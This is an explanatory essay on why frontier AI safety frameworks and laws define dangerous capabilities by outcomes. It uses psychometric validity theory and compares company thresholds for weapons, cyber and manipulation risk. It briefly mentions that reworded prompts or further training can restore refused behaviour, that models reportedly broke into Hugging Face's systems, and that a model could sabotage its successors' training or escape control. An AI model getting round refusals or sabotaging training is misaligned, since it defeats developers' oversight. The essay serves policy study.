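# Why dangerous AI capabilities are defined by outcomes, and when that definition falls short

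## What a capability claim says, and two ways of defining it

In AI safety and policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Since 2023 the largest AI developers have published safety frameworks, documents in which a company commits to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of ability. Legislators have begun to write similar ideas into law. Researchers test models for these abilities with exam questions, simulated tasks, or trials that measure how much a model helps human volunteers.

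Most of these documents define a dangerous capability by the harm a person could do with the model, regardless of how the model arrives at its answers. A model that reasons its way to a dangerous instruction counts the same as one that repeats it from its training data. Yet many researchers regard the difference between reasoning and recall as one of the most important facts about a model. Whether a definition of danger can safely leave out this difference depends first on what kind of claim "this model can do X" is.

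### From a score to a claim

Psychologists have worked on this for much longer than computer scientists. They call the thing a tester wants to measure, such as mathematical ability or anxiety, a construct, and they distinguish it from the test score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test-maker Educational Testing Service, argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. The score is one of many possible indicators of the construct and does not define it.

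According to Messick, two threats affect every test. The test is too narrow, so it misses part of the construct it is meant to measure, and it also picks up something unrelated to that construct. The unrelated factor can lower scores, as when a weak reader does badly on a history paper because its questions are convoluted. It can also raise them. Messick's example is a sight-reading test in which a musician happens to be given a piece they have already practiced. The musician may play it very well, but the judges learn very little about their sight-reading.

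So a score alone supports hardly any claim until someone supplies the reasoning that connects the two. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, a 1990 report, the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed writing out the inferences that lead from the score to the conclusion, then checking whether each is plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, lists four inferences. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about laboratory work correctly. Scoring is the step from the model's answers to the number 80, and it fails if the answer key is wrong. Generalisation is the step to how the model would do on another hundred questions of the same sort. Extrapolation is the step from exam questions to someone using the model's advice in a real laboratory. Implications are what people then do, such as adding safeguards. A company can get the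 scoring and generalisation right without knowing whether the extrapolation holds.

### Two people and ten locks

Suppose a tester gives Ana and Ben the same ten locks, and each opens nine. Ana understands how locks work, while Ben spent a month memorising the movements that open these particular ten but forgot how to open one.

They are equal on the claim "can open these locks". Ben's month of rote practice doesn't matter here, because he still opened nine locks. The claim is about an outcome-defined construct, meaning one defined by what a person can achieve, whatever the means.

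The claim "can open locks" fits Ana far better than Ben. Given ten new locks, Ana will open most of them and Ben will open none, barring luck. How Ben got his nine successes now matters a great deal as evidence, because knowing it would have warned the tester that he would probably fail on the eleventh lock. "Can open locks" is still a claim about outcomes, but it covers a far wider range of them, and it would be true of Ben too if he somehow memorised every lock in existence.

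A process-defined construct also specifies how the result must be reached. "Can work out how an unfamiliar lock opens" is an example. Ben would not meet that description even if he had memorized how every lock in the world opens, because he would never be working anything out.

The right definition depends on who is using it. If the ten locks are on the front doors of the ten houses on one street, the residents have as much to fear from Ben as from Ana, but a locksmith who is hiring should be interested only in Ana.

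Schools have run into the same problem with real tests. Linn (1993), in *Educational Assessment*, described a study of two American school districts that used high-stakes commercial achievement tests. Linn and other researchers wrote alternative tests covering the same content, and put them on the same scale using pupils from districts that did not use the commercial test. They then compared the two districts' results on the familiar and new tests. The results agreed well in only one of the four comparisons, mathematics in one district. In the other three, the familiar test overstated pupils' achievement. The extra points did not carry over to a second test of the same material, though the comparison does not show whether they came from drill or something else.

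A tester can also directly examine how a test-taker reaches an answer. Messick lists methods such as asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem, tracking their eye movements, and timing the separate parts of a task. Psychologists call the results response-process evidence. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are its written reasoning, its internal computations, and how its answers change when a tester alters the question.

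Machine-learning researchers often use outcome definitions, sometimes without noticing how much they leave open. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models by rewarding correct answers, defines capability by the probability P that a model solves a given task within a fixed budget of computation. Tasks where P is practically zero are beyond the model, tasks where P reaches a chosen level δ are within its capability, and tasks in between form the frontier of its learning. The threshold δ works well for separating stable ability from lucky guesses. But the paper also treats a high P as ensuring that the model has the "intrinsic features" the task requires. This does not follow, because a high P can also come from memory, as it does for Ben, whose P is close to 1 for each of the nine locks he remembers.

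### Performance as target and as vehicle

Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, separated two reasons for assessing a performance. Sometimes the assessor cares about the quality of that particular performance, as judges at a skating final do when they decide who skated best that night. More often, Messick thought, the assessor uses the performance to find out about a person's knowledge or skill. A driving examiner, for example, watches a left turn to estimate how well the candidate will make later ones. The same task can serve either purpose. A language teacher who asks a learner to write to the town hall for a permit may grade whether the letter would get the permit, or may grade the grammar.

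The difference affects how people build tests. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, contrasted task-driven with construct-driven assessment. In a task-driven assessment, the tester picks a task worth doing and scores how well people do it, while in a construct-driven one, the tester starts with a skill and looks for tasks that would reveal it. If a bank is locked out of its vault and wants it opened, opening the vault is the target, and it doesn't matter if Ben does it from memory. But if the bank wants to know whom to call next year about a different vault, Ben's success is a vehicle for assessing his skill, and a poor one if he worked from memory.

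Messick treated "authentic" and "direct", the usual words of praise for lifelike tests, as promissory claims. To call a test authentic is to promise that it leaves out nothing important, and to call it direct is to promise that nothing irrelevant affects the result. However closely a test resembles the real thing, the tester still has to show that both promises hold.

Kane's framework allows for a claim that goes beyond a single performance but doesn't attribute a hidden skill. A tester may claim that someone is disposed to succeed over a certain range of tasks without any theory of what causes the success. Kane calls this an observable attribute. Claiming it requires less of the tester than a claim about understanding would, but the tester must still fix the range and sample it fairly. Ben has the attribute for the range "these ten locks" but not for "locks sold in this city", and a tester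 can say so without any view about what goes on in Ben's head.

Some measurement theorists find this too permissive. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues defend a causal concept of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause the differences in scores. On this view, anyone who claims to have measured something needs to give at least a rough account of what produces the score.

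For dangerous capabilities, the observable attribute seems the natural choice. People who fear an attack on a water supply want to know whether it could succeed, and a causal theory of the attacker's competence is irrelevant to that question. The causal view still has some appeal because testers can try only a few tasks in the range and are not allowed to try some of the most important ones. Often they can judge whether the successes will extend to untried tasks only if they have some idea of what produced them.

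### What it takes for a model to be able

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. A recent philosophical account of what it is for an AI model to have a capability, the conditional analysis of model abilities, applies this idea to language models (AI systems, such as those behind chatbots, that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply). The account is easiest to follow as a series of corrections to that simple definition.

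One success clearly isn't enough to show that a model can do a task. A program that strings words together at random will eventually produce any answer, but nobody would call it capable for that reason. So the model must succeed reliably, across many instances of the task. A failure doesn't necessarily show inability either. Ana may fail to open a lock in a dark hallway with frozen fingers and still be able to open locks, and a model may fail under one phrasing of a question and succeed under another. This suggests that a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it does the task reliably. This definition is based entirely on outcomes, and its proponents think it is what machine-learning practitioners mean by capabilities.

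It also counts successes that don't show the ability. If a user tells a model to reply "57" whatever comes next, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model answers correctly without doing any addition. The proponents therefore add their conditional. A model is able to do a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing the task. Being "directed at" a task plays the role that trying plays for people, but the proponents use the term without making any claim about will or intention.

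They also offer a test for whether an output is a real attempt at the task. The output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant part does. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will give a new answer, while the model told to say "57" will still say "57". If "what is 23 + 34" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34", a model that is adding will give the same answer. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test, because they weren't attempts, and counts successes among the rest.

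Success alone doesn't show whether an output was an attempt at the task, because some successes are accidental and some attempts fail. The evaluator also has to ask what process produced the output. In Ben's case, if an unfamiliar lock is slipped in among the ten, his movements no longer have anything to do with the lock in his hand.

The condition on process is milder than it may look, however, because its proponents allow only changes that the model could actually meet in use. If a model succeeds by repeating its training data and never meets a question outside that data, they grant it an ability specific to that setting but not the general ability. In the same way, Ben is able on his one street. The condition is mostly a further claim about outcomes, on tasks slightly different from the ones in the test. If two models behaved identically in every circumstance, no test of this kind could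 distinguish their processes, as the proponents concede, and somebody would have to look inside the models.

The conditional account also helps distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Developers train their models on human ratings so that they decline harmful requests. On this account, the training mostly makes attempts rarer, but the model would still succeed if it tried. That is why a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. A refusal during a test is therefore evidence about propensity but only weak evidence about capability.

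This account runs into trouble in extreme cases. Suppose a model were trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt a task. Most people would say it had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Philosophers discuss a human version of this puzzle, in which a dancer could dance if she tried, except that trying makes her so nervous that she flails. The usual fix is to require that some action actually available to the dancer or the model would lead to success.

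The account does not cover claims that a person can do something using a model. For example, inexperienced programmers might manage to write malware with the help of a model that could not write it alone. Most of the harms in the safety frameworks involve a person using a model in this way, and that person also takes some route to the outcome.

People who write harm thresholds treat performance as the target. They want to know whether an attack could succeed, just as we might ask only whether Ben can open the vault. People who check a model against such a threshold cannot stage the attack, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for the harmful outcome, and infer the harm from the scores. They treat performance as a vehicle, and each of Kane's inferences can fail. To judge whether opening nine locks out of ten shows anything about the vault, testers may need to know how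 Ben opens them, which the threshold deliberately leaves out. How often do testers need that information, and do they overestimate the danger or miss it when they don't have it?

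## How capability thresholds are written

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Counterfactual assistance is help they could not have had otherwise, and OpenAI judges this by comparing the model with unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021. OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it has strong safeguards in place.

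A sentence like this is a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires or encourages a developer to add safeguards once a model reaches it. It specifies the actor (novices), the baseline (the tools of 2021), the task (creating a known threat), the severity of the harm, and the size of the increase in what the actor can do ("meaningful"). OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold does not specify how the model helps the actor.

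### The sum behind the words

The blanks correspond to the terms of an ordinary risk calculation. Take a threat scenario, meaning a described path from an actor with access to the model to a severe harm. Subtract the probability of the harm at the baseline from its probability with the model, multiply the difference by the severity, and add up the results for all the scenarios:

added risk = Σ [P(harm with the model) − P(harm at baseline)] × severity

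As a hypothetical example, suppose a group of amateurs has a 0.1% chance per year of killing 5,000 people, and a model raises that to 0.3%. The model adds 0.002 × 5,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. If a well-funded team has a 0.01% chance per year of killing a million people, and the model raises that to 0.02%, it adds 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. The model triples the amateurs' chances and only doubles the team's, but helping the team adds ten times as many expected deaths.

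None of the four company frameworks compared below sets a threshold as a probability of harm, and their wording differs from the formula. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to any one threat scenario. This rule applies to each term of the sum separately, so a model that added a little to each of twenty scenarios could be rated below High even if it carried more total risk than a model that added a lot to one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, comes closer to the formula because its thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

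The probability of harm also has two parts, the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Capability thresholds mostly concern the chance of success. But OpenAI expects a model rated High to make terror attacks both more likely and more frequent, and frequency depends on how many people try. If easier access tempts more people to try, a test of what the model can do won't measure that part of the increase.

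### Four companies fill in the form

The fourth text is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All four texts keep changing. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July, when version 3.4 took effect. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and Meta's framework is in its second version, under a new name.

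OpenAI's framework is the oldest. In August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document most of which dates to 2023. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the existing cyber threshold in its 2025 wording and concluded that the company's Astra model met it.

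The current texts define the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons as follows, where CDC Class A is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for the most dangerous biological agents.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Task | Severity | Size of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" |
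| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Design and deploy a new weapon | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | Create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
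| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Not stated | Expert develops a new threat, or the model makes a regulated or new one by itself | For the expert's new threat, comparable to a new CDC Class A agent | "Enable", or no human intervention |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Reference scenarios" | Severe | Additional expected harm |
| Google, tracked level | The same | The same | The same | Significant but not severe | Material risk of attacks |
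| Meta, outcome 1 | Low and moderate skill | No general-purpose AI | Known weapons of medium impact | Catastrophic | "Substantially contribute" |
| Meta, outcome 2 | High skill, well resourced | The same | Weapons equal to known high-impact ones | Catastrophic | "Substantially contribute" |
| Meta, outcome 3 | High skill, extensive resources | The same | A biological weapon with new capabilities | Catastrophic | "Meaningfully accelerate" |

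Cyber attacks and manipulation come out less evenly, because the companies do not all cover them.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Task | Severity | Size of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Existing bottlenecks | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of software flaws | As for weapons | Removes the bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a goal | Not stated | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack | Catastrophe | No human intervention |
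| Google, cyber | Not stated | No generative AI | High-impact cyber attacks | Severe | "Sufficient uplift" |
| Meta, cyber 1 | Not stated | No frontier AI | Compromise an organisation with typical security | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Significantly less cost or time |
| Meta, cyber 2 | Not stated | No frontier AI | Exploit flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find | The same | Significantly less cost or time |
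| Meta, cyber 3 | Not stated | No frontier AI | Fraud, extortion and scams at scale | The same | Significantly less cost or time |
| Google, manipulation (exploratory) | Not stated | No generative AI | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | Severe | "Systematically and substantially" |

The size column is the weakest part of all four texts. "Significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially" depend on the judgement of whoever applies them, so two committees could read the same test results and disagree. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Meta defines size most precisely in its second cyber scenario, where it measures the model against a month of expert work.

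The companies' rules for which risks deserve a threshold partly explain the gaps in the tables. Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible today without general-purpose AI) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI uses nearly the same list, acknowledges the influence of Meta's framework, and adds that the risk must be measurable. Harm from manipulation might build up slowly over many conversations, and a slow harm that people can partly undo fails Meta's last condition. Google has a manipulation threshold but calls it exploratory, and cites the slower pace of the harm as a reason against costly security. OpenAI's measurability condition may also help explain why it has no threshold for nuclear and radiological threats, which it keeps in a separate category for further research. Google's weapons threshold covers these threats.

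Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyber attacks or manipulation, so no level of ability in either area automatically triggers the commitments in its policy. It says it addresses risks outside the policy through its usage rules and other research, so an empty cell does not prove that a company ignores the danger.

### One model, several baselines

None of the thresholds compares a new model with what rival companies already offer. Each baseline leaves out some or all of modern AI. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's includes the best AI models of 2023, but only in the threshold for novel weapons. Google's excludes only generative AI, so it rises whenever ordinary software or laboratory services improve. Meta writes "absent Frontier AI capabilities" in its cyber scenarios and "without access to general-purpose AI" in its conditions for including a risk. The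 second phrase also excludes small, old chatbots, which are general-purpose AI but not at the frontier.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict on the same model. Suppose a team's chance of completing some harmful project is 2% with the tools of 2021, 2.5% with everything available today except generative AI, 3% with the best models of 2023, and 5% with today's non-frontier models. A new model raises it to 7%, and the agreed threshold for alarm is an increase of five percentage points. Against the tools of 2021, the model reaches the threshold. Against the other baselines, the increase is 4.5, 4 and 2 points, so the model is judged safe.

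How much the choice of baseline matters depends on how much the models of the last few years helped. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. If that was right, the models of 2023 added too little to the tools of 2021 to cross a threshold, and the choice between those two years matters only for models close to the threshold. The choice between "no AI" and "no frontier AI" seems to matter more. Frontier models become ordinary within a year, so a baseline that excludes only frontier models comes to include the abilities that worried people a year earlier.

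A frozen baseline prevents that kind of drift. If every company compared its new model only with the best model already on sale, ten releases in a row could each add one point. None would reach a threshold of five, but together they would make the team in the example ten points more likely to succeed. However, a threshold with a frozen baseline stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it. In 2030 a mediocre model might give novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, even if every phone already carried a better model.

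The companies deal with this by considering rivals' models later, when they decide whether to release their own. Google may count it in a model's favour that another publicly available model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because the new release would then add little risk. It can therefore find that a model has reached a threshold and still judge the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

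### Working backwards from the harm

Meta calls its method outcomes-led. It first identifies a catastrophic outcome, then works out causal pathways that could be sufficient to cause it, which become the threat scenarios. For each scenario, it lists the model abilities and tendencies that would make it possible, and only then chooses tests. Google also starts from severe harm. It analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to that harm, and defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to take part in them.

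A bank could reason about its vault in the same way. The outcome it wants to prevent is a thief emptying the vault. One path is to get past the lock, and another is to persuade a guard to open the door. For the first path, the thief must be able to open this particular lock and to reach it without setting off the alarm. Those two abilities are the minimal set for that path, because the theft fails if either is missing. The set does not include a general ability to open locks, since the thief could memorise the movements for this one.

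The word "minimal" therefore helps keep the definition tied to outcomes, because it excludes anything the harm does not require. That rules out understanding, unless some step of the path cannot be done without it. The word "foreseeable" is a weak point in the method. Meta admits that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario, and a model might reach the outcome by a path nobody had considered. The list of minimal capabilities would then be wrong even though the right outcome had been chosen.

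The last step, from capabilities to tests, can change a threshold's form considerably. For its first two cyber outcomes, Meta begins with a set of simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten independent tries at each. A model that scores below 75% in every category stays at the lowest risk level. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and blocks that deployment until harder and more realistic tests have been run. The score is the probability that at least one of the ten tries succeeds, so a puzzle that the model solves on 13% of single attempts scores about 75%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.87^10, or roughly 25%. Scoring this way is sensible because an attacker can try again. But at this stage Meta measures only whether the model can solve the puzzles, with no baseline for judging what a person gains from using it.

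### Where the route slips back in

All sixteen misuse thresholds in the tables describe an outcome that a person or a model could cause, and none mentions whether the model reasons or recalls. Several do include wording about how the outcome is produced, and some of that wording matters more than the rest.

OpenAI's Critical level uses the phrase "without human intervention" twice, once for biological threats and once for cyber attacks. The phrase limits who does the work, so under a strict reading, a model that needed one small correction from its user would not qualify, though the harm might be just as great. The phrase makes more sense as shorthand for scale, because skilled attackers are scarce and a model that can work alone lets one person run many attacks at once. OpenAI seems to read it loosely, too. When it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, it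 described the condition as working without a person "guiding each step", which would allow a fair amount of human help.

Anthropic's policy refers to AI systems that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. A model does this if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of leading specialists, a number Anthropic puts in the hundreds. The threshold therefore concerns what the team can achieve, whether or not the model really understands biology.

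Of the three phrases, Meta's "PhD level knowledge" most clearly describes the model itself rather than its effects. Meta lists it as an example of an enabling capability for weapons made by highly skilled actors. A model could show that knowledge on an exam and still be of little use to someone whose difficulties are practical. This doesn't affect Meta's ratings as written, because they depend on whether the model contributes to the threat scenario. In practice, though, testers often begin with the enabling capabilities and can easily treat an exam score as a substitute for testing the scenario. Google's level for stealth, which is not a misuse threshold, goes further and refers to a model's "instrumental reasoning abilities."

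The word "novel" matters more than any of these. It describes the outcome, a weapon or attack that does not yet exist, and also limits how a model can reach it. Nobody can memorise a complete recipe for something that does not exist, so a model that can only repeat its training data cannot meet the threshold by itself. Such a model may still recall most of the pieces while a human expert supplies the originality, which is one reason OpenAI counts a model that enables an expert to develop a novel threat.

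For known weapons, much of what a model can recite from its training data was already on the internet or in a library, where a novice with the tools of 2021 could have found it. The formula subtracts that part. Whatever the model adds by collecting scattered material, explaining it clearly and answering questions still counts. A company's definition therefore doesn't need to mention where the model's answers come from, as long as the company measures the baseline honestly.

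How a model succeeds on a test affects how strong the result is as evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks on turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The wording of the Critical threshold didn't require this, but the threshold covers previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI needed to know whether Astra would also succeed on flaws it had not seen.

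### Redrawing the line for novel weapons

The content of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has changed considerably, though its form has stayed the same. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. It rewrote the entire policy in February 2026, then changed the novel weapons threshold again in May, with the stated aim of better tracking the threat that concerned it. The table above shows the May wording, which the July version kept. Some of the differences between that wording and the March 2025 text date from the February rewrite.

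The 2025 description concerned a state programme, while the new one concerns a smaller team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it has in mind the sorts of teams that would be realistic for threat actors. The old phrase "substantially uplift" could also cover a model that only speeds up people who already know what they are doing. Under the new wording, the model must take the place of a specialist the team lacks, throughout the project.

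The change of actor makes the threshold easier to reach, because a smaller team has more to gain from a model that replaces specialists than a state programme that may already employ them. The requirement that the model replace scarce expertise makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that halved the time an experienced team needed might have counted under the old description, but under the new one it would also have to do the work of the missing specialist. Anyone comparing 2025 and 2026 verdicts on novel weapons needs to know which description each one used.

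### What the law counts as catastrophe

Legislators set very different values for some of the same terms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

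The statute's numerical thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's, which are thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its wording on how the harm comes about is similar to the companies'. "Expert-level" is close to "PhD level", and the condition on human oversight resembles "without human intervention". The statute also contains a partial baseline. It excludes harm from information that the model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. A defence lawyer could invoke this exclusion even where the information was public only in scattered pieces and the model helped by assembling them.

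New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Companies handle differences between legal definitions and their own by keeping separate documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without adopting any statutory definition, and addresses the specific thresholds in California's SB 53 in other compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.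 A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law without meeting its developer's own definition of severe harm.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a number of deaths. It is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, narrows this to named risks that developers must always assess, including weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Its wording on weapons and cyber offence is close to that of the companies' thresholds. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they can have. Developers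 that follow the code must assess manipulation even if their own frameworks have no threshold for it.

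## Why the thresholds name outcomes

With few exceptions, companies and legislators define their thresholds only by what someone could achieve with a model. They could instead have asked whether the model understands biology, or whether it works out an attack rather than repeating one from its training data. Five reasons might justify their choice. The companies or outside researchers have given some of them, and the others are inferences from the thresholds' wording.

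### The harm is the same

A theft costs a bank as much, and a chemical attack hurts people as badly, whether a model recalled the instructions or worked them out. This reason for naming outcomes is inferred from how companies define severe harm. They count deaths and dollars lost, and it would be odd for them to discount a death because the model had memorized the instructions.

But thresholds are meant to prevent harm. Before a theft, the bank wants to know how likely it is and how to stop it, and both depend on the thief. Changing the lock stops Ben, who knows only the old one, but barely slows Ana down. Similarly, if a model is dangerous only because it memorised certain documents, its developer can try leaving them out of the next model's training data. If the model can work out their contents from ordinary textbooks, leaving them out won't help much.

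How a model could cause harm matters a great deal when a company chooses a safeguard, but less when it decides whether it needs one, because the harm is possible either way. A company can set an outcome threshold, notice that a model has reached it, and only then investigate how. The hard part is noticing, because testers have only proxy tasks to go on. How the model completes those tasks is then evidence of whether it could cause the real harm.

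### What stays the same as models improve

Meta wants thresholds that will last, and argues that the catastrophes worth preventing are "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model. An epidemic that kills thousands of people is as worth preventing now as it was in 2023. Suppose a company had instead set its threshold in 2023 at a certain score on a biology exam. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company would by now have several models over its threshold and would not know which were dangerous.

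Companies have kept changing the outcomes they watch for. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from its list and moved nuclear and radiological threats into its category for further research. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, lists similar changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which removed radiological and nuclear weapons and added "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with wide access to sensitive systems manipulates the training or deployment of its successors. Meta also expects to add and remove outcomes.

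OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and thought the problem needed solutions across society. It moved nuclear threats partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, and partly because physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, limit what a model can add. Anthropic's new policy gave no explanation for dropping nuclear weapons. No company made these changes because it had decided that a nuclear explosion was less bad. The harms themselves are as durable as Meta claims, but each company's list depends on which harms it currently considers likely, testable and its own responsibility.

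Meta's argument also contrasts outcomes only with the particular capabilities of today's models, and doesn't discuss process definitions. A threshold such as "can reason about a disease it has never seen" would outlast any exam just as well as "can help cause an epidemic". Durability is a good reason not to write thresholds as test scores, but it isn't a reason to choose between describing results and describing reasoning. Meta keeps no fixed set of evaluations, so that it can replace old ones as models improve, but its framework still includes a cutoff of 75% on simple hacking puzzles, which could become outdated just as an exam score would.

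### Agreeing on what happened

Researchers disagree about whether language models reason, and some of the disagreement is about what the word means. If a threshold required a model to reason, a company might have to settle that dispute before deciding whether to add safeguards.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses a similar problem. It proposes a scheme for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. After comparing existing definitions, the paper adopts six principles, the first of which is to focus on capabilities, not processes. It concludes that a system could count as AGI without thinking or understanding as people do, and without consciousness, which it notes scientists have no agreed way to measure. The grades depend instead on how a system's performance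 compares with that of skilled adults. The paper defines general intelligence, not danger, so applying the principle to dangerous capabilities is an inference, though an easy one.

Defining thresholds by outcomes produces only limited agreement. Suppose two experts watch a model complete 18 of 20 difficult tasks. They agree on the score, but one thinks the model had seen the answers in training and the other thinks it worked them out, so they expect very different results on the next 20. A threshold concerns what the model can do in general, including on tasks nobody has given it yet, and the experts still disagree about that.

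The experts are better off, though, because they can now test the model on 20 new tasks without first defining reasoning. OpenAI did this with Astra when it replaced a familiar set of software flaws with recent ones. The method fails when testers can't write new tasks of the right kind or can't safely run them, as with the design of a new weapon. In those cases, the experts have to argue about how the model got its 18 successes, because they have little other evidence.

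### What outsiders can check

To find out whether a model recalled an answer, a tester would ideally search its training data, read its hidden reasoning, or examine its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers of closed models keep most of this private, but they can share results more easily. If a company claims that its model can break into a widely used program, an outsider allowed to see the attack code can test it on a copy of the program. Meta gives a demonstration like this, on a critical flaw in popular software, as an example of what would earn a model a High rating for its second cyber outcome. Outcome thresholds therefore give outsiders a better chance of checking a company's claims, though that this is a reason for using them is also an inference.

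How much an outcome threshold helps outsiders check a company's claims depends on the domain. For weapons, outsiders can check only the proxy tasks and the company's reasoning about them, and they may not be able to check even those. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, but the public doesn't get those versions. Someone who puts the same questions to the released chatbot will mostly see refusals, which reveal little about what the model could do. The advantage seems large for cyber attacks, where code either works or doesn't, but it is small for biology unless the company gives outsiders access.

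The companies have made limited promises to allow outside review. OpenAI says it will bring in independent evaluators if a release seems to need deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Meta points out that anyone can examine the models it releases openly. According to Anthropic's (2026) policy update log, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Before that change, Williams and Freund objected that independent review happened only under narrow conditions and that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

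### Paying for safeguards

Safeguards are expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Strict security also slows research. A company that applied such measures to every model would waste money on harmless ones and might have less to spend on dangerous ones. This is a reason to tie safeguards to the harm a model adds, which outcome thresholds are meant to describe.

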